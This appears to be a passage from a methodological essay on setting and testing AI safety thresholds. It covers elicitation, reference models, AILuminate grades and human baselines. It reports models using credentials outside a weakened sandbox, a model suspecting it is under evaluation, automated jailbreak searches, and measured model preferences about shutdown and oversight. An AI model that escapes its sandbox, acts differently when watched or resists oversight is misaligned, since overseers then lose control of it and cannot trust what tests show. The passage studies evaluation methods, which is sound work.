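Suppose the developer tests this model with 500 questions under ten templates and averages everything. By the rules for a crossed design, the absolute standard error is 1.8 points and Φ is 0.968. The margin for 95% confidence is only 3 points, so the score of 70 is comfortably below 75. But the model is more likely than not to score above 75 under at least one of the ten templates. The developer has a precise estimate of average performance, which is the wrong quantity here, and adding templates would bring Φ even closer to 1.

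Two models can also have the same average but very different maximums. Suppose both have a universe score of 70, but their scores vary across templates with standard deviations of 2 and 8 points. Their expected best scores across ten templates are 73.1 and 82.3. This happens when models differ in their sensitivity to the template, as they did with the scaffold in Gringras's study. If templates shifted all models equally, ranking by the maximum and ranking by the average would give the same order.

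The normal distribution is a simplification. Testers don't choose prompts at random, and a skilled tester learns from each failed attempt, so ten deliberate attempts may raise the score more than ten random ones. On the other hand, scores can't exceed 100, and better wording won't give a model a skill it lacks altogether. The 5.5 points therefore illustrate the size of the problem on a benchmark with modest template effects, but don't predict the elicitation gap of any real model.

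### Counting only strong elicitation

Someone who accepts the objection can keep the theory but restrict the universe to strong set-ups, because a weak prompt is not a fair test of whether a model crosses a red line. The universe score is then the average over those set-ups, and the error formulas apply as before.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, comes close to defining such a universe. It includes the enhancements that a motivated bad actor could be expected to make to a model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing time. The European Commission's chapter asks developers to match both the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the tools and scaffolds of the products in which customers will use it.

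On the invented benchmark, suppose the strong templates are the best tenth. Under the normal assumption, their average score is 6.3 points above the average for all templates, and their standard deviation is only 1.5 points. Their average is slightly higher than the expected best of ten random templates, because ten random draws include a template from the best tenth only 65% of the time. Because strong templates vary less, testing one of them gives a more precise result than testing one random template.

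Finding the strong templates takes time, skilled staff and computing power, though. The European Commission's chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and calls for qualified teams and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Between full assessments, it lets developers run lighter evaluations that need not meet the requirements for elicitation. Results from these are weak evidence that a model is still below a red line.

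The universe of set-ups also goes out of date. When someone invents a better scaffold, last year's strong set-ups become average, and a model that the developer cleared using them may no longer be below the red line.

Defining "strong" is also a judgement, and the developer making it may have a commercial reason to keep its model below the threshold. If the developer describes the set-up, an outside tester can check whether it was good enough. *Frontier Lag* audited how well academic papers in five fields document the set-up behind their claims about capability.

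Strong elicitation also conflicts with fair ranking. A scaffold that one developer has tuned to its own model may not suit any other, so if every model gets its best scaffold, the models are tested under different conditions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, but for a red line the relevant score would be Astra's 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. A developer that needs both a ranking and a threshold decision should run both kinds of test.

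### Estimating the maximum

The other option is to search for the best set-up and report its score. Messing showed that a developer can inflate a score by trying ten set-ups and publishing the best, which is a problem for a leaderboard. For a red line, though, the best of the ten scores is much more useful than the average.

The highest observed score still overstates how well its set-up performs, because picking the highest score favours scores raised by luck. For example, if a model answers the same questions under each of ten templates, the scores differ because of chance and how well those particular questions suit each template, as well as real differences between the templates.

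| Questions per template | Highest observed score above the model's average (points) | Real advantage of the chosen template (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

With 100 questions, almost half of the apparent advantage is luck. The testers can remove this bias by running the chosen template again on new questions, which requires another 500 answers beyond the 5,000 from the search. If they can't collect those, the overstatement at least makes the safety assessment more cautious.

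They also have to decide when to stop searching. In the normal model, the expected maximum keeps rising with the number of templates, from 5.5 points for ten to 9.0 for a hundred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and it leaves open how much elicitation is enough. Any reported maximum therefore needs to come with a description of the effort behind it, such as the number of set-ups, the hours of expert work and the computing budget.

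Predicting what a longer search would find is risky because the maximum depends on rare templates, whereas the average and variance can be estimated from typical ones. Two benchmarks with the same $\sigma^2(t)$ and $\sigma^2(mt)$ could have very different maximums if one had a few unusually effective templates. A sample of ten templates will usually contain none of the kind that occurs once in a hundred.

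The best score also depends on whether the maximum is taken over runs of the whole test or over attempts at each task. A model that completes a task in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. The 65% is the relevant figure for someone who needs one success and can recognise it. Taking the best attempt per task is sensible only if luck alone can't produce a success. On multiple-choice questions with four options, for example, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

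### Statistical tests for a red line

A developer can treat a model as safe until the evidence shows that it is above the line, or as dangerous until the evidence shows that it is below. With the line at 75, one template and a standard error of 4.1 points, the first rule at 95% confidence would catch a model with a universe score of 80 only 33% of the time. The second rule would wrongly clear that model about 0.2% of the time, but it would also restrict a model at 70, which is below the line, 67% of the time.

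OpenAI was reasoning by the second rule when it reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar rule from Anthropic's policy, which let the company keep its existing standard of safeguards if testing showed that a model was "sufficiently below" the thresholds. The rule used the word "sufficiently" instead of a numerical margin.

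*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives advice for studies of harmful uplift, the extra ability to do harm that people get from using a model. It argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so these studies should reverse some habits of behavioural science. It recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would worry them, and recruit enough participants to detect an effect of that size at least 95% of the time.

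It also warns against reading "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small study will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists. It recommends an equivalence test instead. Researchers set bounds in advance, then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below the upper bound and one to show that it is above the lower bound, though only the upper bound matters for a red line.

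Researchers who run many tests usually demand stronger evidence from each one, to avoid false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless model sets off at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises a lenient correction, because a strict one can hide real risks, and recommends reporting results with and without the correction.

These standards are hard to meet. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model with a universe score of 70 is below 75. If the test should have a 5% risk of clearing a model at exactly 75 and a 95% chance of clearing this one, the standard error must be at most 1.5 points. The design with 500 questions and ten templates has a standard error of 1.8 points and would clear the model 86% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 30 templates, or 15,000 answers. Even that would show only that the model's average over templates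 is below 75. Showing the same for its best performance would require running the test on strong set-ups.

### Rates of harmful behaviour

Some thresholds concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when the system will attempt it. The European Commission's chapter calls such tendencies propensities and allows developers to include them in risk tiers alongside capabilities. Examples include tendencies to make things up, discriminate, or ignore the limits of a task.

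For many safety red lines, the average is the right target. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the number of people harmed depends on the average rate over all conversations. The rate in the worst possible conversation matters less, unless someone can deliberately cause that conversation.

The average should be weighted by how people use the model. If a share $w_t$ of use happens under condition t, the universe score is

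$$\mu_m = \sum_t w_t\,\mu_{mt}$$

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra had an error rate of 16.7% at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort on prompts that OpenAI designed to induce errors. The weights given to the two effort levels can therefore decide whether the model meets a threshold. Suppose a company allowed an error rate of at most 10%. If 80% of its requests used low effort and the rest maximum effort, the weighted rate would be 14.2% and the model would fail. If only 40% used low effort, the rate would be 9.3% and it would pass. These prompts are harder than ordinary ones, so none of these figures is the rate users would see.

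Tests of misbehaviour often use unusual situations because the behaviour is otherwise too rare to measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox.

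| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With 1,800 independent scenarios, the last two figures each have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test can't distinguish Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.2, though it clearly distinguishes both from Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure is far too high as an estimate of the rate in real use, since ordinary work rarely forces a choice between failing and breaking out. If 1 in 10,000 tasks forced that choice, and the model behaved as it did in the test, the rate would be about 3 per million tasks. Anyone setting a threshold on this test has to say whether it applies to the 3.1% or to the 3 per million.

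The model may also behave differently when it isn't being tested. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Being in a test is a condition that never varies during testing, so it affects every score, and adding scenarios can't average out its effect.

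Simulating real use is one way to get closer to the right conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating the company's internal traffic on Codex, its coding agent. Sampling from real traffic applies the weights $w_t$ automatically, at least for users who resemble OpenAI's staff.

Confirming that a violation rate is very low takes a very large test. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time in a test that offers the model a forbidden target, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. The violation rate therefore fell from 5.51% to 0.07%, a factor of almost 80. OpenAI ran this test without the safety prompts that it adds in deployment. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 independent runs with no violations, and more if any occur.

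Average performance is the wrong target when someone chooses the conditions in order to cause harm. An attacker searches for a model's bad answers and needs only one that works, whereas ordinary users meet them by chance. Safeguards against dangerous requests therefore need a threshold for the worst case a determined person could find, even if the model very rarely gives harmful answers in ordinary conversations.

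Safeguards against the worst case also block some harmless requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around its safeguards while it worked on blocking fewer harmless requests. The success rate of attacks and the rate of blocked harmless requests need separate thresholds, the first for the worst case among attackers and the second for the average among legitimate users. A better filter can block fewer harmless requests without weakening protection against attacks. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with its public model Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that the company considers the safeguards as robust as before.

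## Thresholds set against a reference model or human baseline

A cut-off can be a reference model's score instead of a fixed number. For example, a company can run an older model through the same test as the new one and require the new one to score at least as high or, for a dangerous skill, no higher. This makes the decision relative, so if the test is ten points too hard for every model, both scores fall by ten points and the gap between them stays the same. But the reference's score contains errors too, and the gap shows only how the new model compares with the reference, which may itself be unsafe.

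### The error in the gap

If the reference takes the same items under the same template as the new model, shared shifts cancel, as they do on a leaderboard. The error in the gap then has variance $2\sigma^2(\delta)$, provided the two models' interactions are uncorrelated. Against a fixed cut-off, the error variance is $\sigma^2(\Delta)$, which is $\sigma^2(\delta)$ plus the components that all models share. Using a reference therefore removes the shared components but adds another $\sigma^2(\delta)$, so it reduces the total only if the shared components are larger than $\sigma^2(\delta)$.

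The company can also test k references and compare the new model with their average. The references' interactions then partly average out, and the variance is

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)\sigma^2(\delta)$$

The table gives the standard error, in points, of a model's distance from the line on the invented benchmark with 500 items.

| Line | One random template | Five random templates | One fixed template |
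|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| One reference | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Average of two references | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Average of five references | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average of very many references | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

With one random template, comparing a model with a single reference instead of a cut-off lowers the error only from 4.1 to 3.7 points. A model 2 points on the right side of the threshold gets the wrong verdict 31% of the time against the cut-off and 30% of the time against the reference. With five references, the rate falls to 24%. For a claim about one fixed template, the model and the reference share only the item-difficulty component of the error, so a single reference gives a larger error than the cut-off, and it takes three references to match it.

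Comparing with a reference model helps much more when most of the shift in scores is shared between models. For the eight ImageNet classifiers, a fixed cut-off on one randomly chosen test set would have had an error of about 8 points, while a comparison with one reference classifier would have had an error of less than 1 point. By contrast, Gringras's sycophancy scores had almost no shared shift under map-reduce. The individual models' changes had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, so the change in the gap between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 18 points.

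These formulas assume that the two models' interactions are uncorrelated. A template probably affects a model and its predecessor from the same developer in similar ways, and these shared effects also cancel, which makes the predecessor a more precise reference than an unrelated model. If the two models' relative errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap would be $\sigma^2(\delta)$ instead of twice that, and the 3.7 points would fall to 2.6.

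### Equating

Examination boards had this problem long before AI developers did. They write a new paper every year, and some candidates who would have passed the previous year's paper would fail a harder one. A common remedy is equating, which adjusts scores for the paper's difficulty. The board repeats some questions from the earlier paper. Suppose this year's candidates score 3 points lower on the repeated questions and 8 points lower on the paper as a whole. The repeated questions suggest that the candidates are about 3 points weaker, so the paper is about 5 points harder, and in the simplest version the board adds 5 points to everyone's score.

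Repeated questions work less well for AI models, because a question that has leaked into the training data is easier the second time. Repeated models are a better link. A pupil who sits two papers learns from the first, but testers can give both versions of a benchmark to the same archived model without changing it. If k archived models, each written r, take the old version I and the new version J, the new model's score on the old scale is

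$$X_{mJ} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_r (X_{rI} - X_{rJ})$$

The adjusted score estimates the model's level on the old version with error variance $(1 + 2/k)\,\sigma^2(\delta)$, because each of the $k$ archived models contributes one interaction with each version. The eight ImageNet classifiers lost 11.5 points on average on the new images. Adding 11.5 to each new score brings it within 1.2 points of that classifier's old score.

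Equating keeps the original cut-off, so a score of 80 still represents the same level as when the company chose it. A rule such as "at least as good as last year's model" is not tied to a fixed level in this way. Suppose the company knows last year's model's level only from one earlier test with its own items and template. Adding the estimated gap between the models to that old estimate gives the new model's level with an error of the square root of 0.001697 + 0.001387, or 5.6 points. Testing the new model directly against the cut-off gives an error of 4.1 points. The reference model helps estimate the new model's level only if the company knows the reference's own level well, for example from tests under many templates.

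### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots against a reference, using a method described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Testers send each chatbot prompts that invite dangerous or illegal answers in 12 hazard categories, and a group of specialised language models flags the answers that violate the standard. The score S is the percentage of answers flagged.

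| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's S |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

Only the top grade has a fixed cut-off. The reference score is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

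Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the judging models the largest source of uncertainty. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges also flag many harmless answers. The same judges evaluate the reference, which Ghosh and colleagues think substantially reduces the effect of these errors on grades.

Judge errors cancel only partly because AILuminate divides the scores instead of subtracting them. Suppose a system actually violates the standard on 1% of prompts and the reference does so on 4%. The ratio is 0.25, which should earn the system a grade of Very Good. If the judges also flag 2% of harmless answers, the two scores become 2.98% and 5.92%. The difference barely changes, but the ratio rises to 0.503 and the grade drops to Good. False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so bad systems look better than they are and good ones look worse. If the judges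 instead missed half of all violations, the ratio would be exactly right and the difference would halve.

The limit for an Excellent grade makes no allowance for false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a flawless system would score about 2%, twenty times the limit. None of the 15 systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* received the grade. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

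A reference can't remove the errors on Ghosh and colleagues' list that are interactions. A set of prompts may suit one system better than another, and judges may favor one system over another. In Messing's safety experiment, which took its requests from AILuminate's demonstration set, the judges disagreed mostly about particular items. Messing notes that his method doesn't capture interactions between the answering system and the judge, so the size of this error is unknown.

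The grades for single hazards are less stable than the overall grade. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard in each language, 12,000 in all. If a system and its reference both violate the standard on 1% of prompts, each will produce about ten violations per hazard. If their answers are independent, chance would put the ratio of their violations outside the range for Good more than a quarter of the time. Over all 12,000 prompts, that would happen about once in a thousand tests.

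Grades also depend on the choice of reference. Gemma 2 9b, an accessible system, is graded Very Good, so it produced at most half as many violations as the reference. If MLCommons had used the best accessible system instead of the second best, the present reference would have at least twice as many violations as the new one and would be graded Fair or Poor.

### What "Good" means

Ghosh and colleagues want, among other aims, a single grade that helps non-experts decide whether to release or buy a system. That decision requires an absolute judgment, but the grade is mostly relative. MLCommons describes the grade both ways. One answer on its question page defines Good as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art, and the next defines it as the minimum acceptable level. According to the results page, good grades indicate that a system's risk is no higher than the reference's,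 "not that it is risk free", but the scale also gives Good to a system with 1.4 times as many violations as the reference.

A system may be about as safe as its competitors and still not be safe enough. If the reference gave violating answers to 4% of the 12,000 prompts, a system could give 700 violating answers and still be graded Good. If those answers helped someone build a weapon, a buyer might reasonably reject both the system and the reference.

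Comparing a system with a reference also cancels shifts that matter to users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good" safety ratings on AILuminate under standard use, and that safety fell for every model tested when testers used prompts designed to get round the safeguards. Cancelling the effect of a lenient judge is an improvement because the leniency is a fault in the test, but attacks happen to deployed systems. If an attack raised one system's violation rate from 1% to 10% and the reference's from 4% to 40%, the ratio would be 0.25 both times, and the grade would not show that the system's violation rate had risen tenfold.

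Ghosh and colleagues describe preliminary work by the company PRISM Eval, in which an automated search raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others, so the ratio might change in either direction under attack.

The threshold also moves over time. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve, which would raise the standard for every system. A system with 2% violations is rated Good while the reference also has 2%, but Fair once the reference falls to 0.8%, even if the system hasn't changed. This may suit a buyer who wants the safest product available, but anyone tracking whether chatbots are becoming safer needs the violation percentages, measured with the same prompts and judges. MLCommons ties each official score to a version of the benchmark, so readers can at least tell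 which threshold applied.

### New models and their predecessors

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 was below its CB-2 threshold partly because the model was similar to the earlier Mythos 5.1. The European Union's code of practice allows similar reasoning. It has a category of "similarly safe or safer models", which developers identify by comparison with a "safe reference model". According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer need not publish a summary of its safety report for such a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that developers need not bring in outside evaluators if a model is already proven comparably safe.

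*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with a developer that trains three models of different sizes together. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, the clause can cover the smaller one. The argument is plausible for dangerous skills, which the smaller model is likely to have to a lesser degree. It is weaker for safeguards, because the same refusal training may work less well on the smaller model, which would be an interaction between the training and the model.

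When testing for a dangerous skill, comparing a model with a reference model helps guard against a weak test. If a poor scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold, but its gap to the reference model stays the same. However, the gap disappears if the test is so hard that both models score near zero. It can also look too small if engineers built the scaffold around the older model, because that scaffold may not bring out what the new one can do.

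How much evidence a developer needs depends on the tolerance. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that a new model is at most 5 points more capable than the reference. With one template, the standard error is 3.7 points, so the new model must score at least 1.1 points below the reference to pass. An equally capable model would pass only 38% of the time. With five templates and the same 500 questions, it would pass 80% of the time. Without a confidence requirement like this, a small, noisy test makes almost any two models look similar, and under the European code a developer that finds its model similar can also skip the outside evaluation that might have corrected the finding.

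Small tolerances add up when each release is compared only with the previous one. If each may exceed its predecessor by 2 points, the fifth may be 10 points above the original reference without any single comparison exceeding the tolerance. Comparing every release with the original reference prevents this, provided the developer keeps that model and can still run it under the current conditions.

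The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model that meets this definition today may therefore not meet it in two years, though it could do as much harm as before. The Act's threshold for training computation, by contrast, stays the same unless someone amends it.

### People as the reference

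A comparison with people is easier to grasp than a percentage score. According to a summary of the International AI Safety Report (2026), leading systems in 2025 outperformed PhD-level experts on science benchmarks, and an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. The summary also calls AI performance "jagged", because systems still fail at some tasks that seem simple.

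Jaggedness is an interaction between items and the kind of test-taker, and it limits how much of a test's difficulty a human baseline can cancel. Suppose item difficulty varies as much for people as for models, with variance $\sigma^2(i)$, and the two difficulties have a correlation of $\rho$. The error that item difficulty contributes to the gap then has variance

$$\frac{2(1 - \rho)\,\sigma^2(i)}{n_i}$$

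This part of the error would be zero if people and models found exactly the same items hard. With a fixed cut-off it would be $\sigma^2(i)/n_i$, so the human baseline reduces it only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Otherwise, a set of questions that happens to be easy for people can make a capable model look weaker than the experts.

Most other shifts shared by all models don't cancel against a human baseline either. An awkward template that lowers every model's score doesn't affect an expert reading the question on a screen. Human scores also depend on their own conditions, such as the time allowed, payment, and internet access. A judge's leniency does cancel if the same judge marks both the human and model answers without knowing who wrote them and doesn't prefer the style of either.

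The experts are also a sample. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten experts has a standard error of 4.7 points. Combining this in quadrature with the 4.1 points of the invented benchmark, with $\rho$ at 0.5, gives a combined standard error of 6.3 points. More questions or templates would reduce the 4.1, but only more experts would reduce the 4.7.

One of Messing's experiments suggests that a single person can be an unreliable baseline. Nine people judged how favourable 50 answers about state institutions were to one country or another. Their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the reliability of all nine together was 0.85. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of three of them together would have been about 0.65. These were judgements of opinion, and experts answering factual questions may vary less.

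In a competition, humans and machines face the same challenges, but the result depends on who enters. An agent that beats 95% of teams would beat a smaller share if beginners did not enter. The threshold for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad also depends on the contestants. The Olympiad sets its medal cutoffs each year after seeing the results, so that roughly one contestant in twelve receives gold. The cutoff is therefore lower when contestants find the paper hard. If the paper is hard for people but easy for machines, the lower cutoff makes it easier for a machine to reach gold.

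A human baseline moves more slowly than an AI one. Experts in 2026 are probably about as good as those in 2024, unless they now work with AI tools. But a model that performs below expert level isn't necessarily safe. It could know less than a virologist and still teach a novice something dangerous, so a threshold set at expert level tests only whether the model could replace the expert.

### Standardised scores

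Instead of choosing a reference, researchers sometimes rescale each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they do this separately for each template, each model's score becomes its distance, in standard deviations, from the average of all the models. This removes the templates' main effects, but it also removes the information about whether the models as a group did well.

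Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested whether the preferences that AI models express depend on how one asks. He presented 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models, using five ways of eliciting a preference. In one, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another, it gave the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another. Hung repeated every measurement five times.

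Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument because the instruments produce numbers in different units. If one model rates three outcomes 60, 70 and 80 and another rates them 10, 20 and 30, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This keeps the order and relative spacing of each model's outcomes but removes information about whether the model accepts or rejects most of them. It also makes the variance components for models, instruments and their interaction zero by construction, and Hung warns that these zeros give no information about the real effects.

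The interactions with outcomes remain, and they are large. Differences that changed with the instrument made up 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's profile from another's. When Hung simulated data without any instrument effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and at most 44.2%. The generalizability coefficient for a profile was 0.348 with all five instruments and 0.051 with one instrument and one repetition. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. These estimates come from five models because the other three gave too many unusable answers.

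The coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, the highest of the 15 outcomes. Hung's scores support the claim that the models differ consistently in where they place oversight among those outcomes, which is narrower than his conclusion that another instrument would reproduce whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight. A model that welcomed every outcome and one that resisted every outcome could have the same standardised score for oversight, so the coefficient can't show that any model would accept it.

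Standardising can exclude a model whose absolute level is clear. On the exchange-rate instrument, Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero for every item that Hung could score. It was excluded because its answers did not vary between outcomes, which left nothing to standardise.
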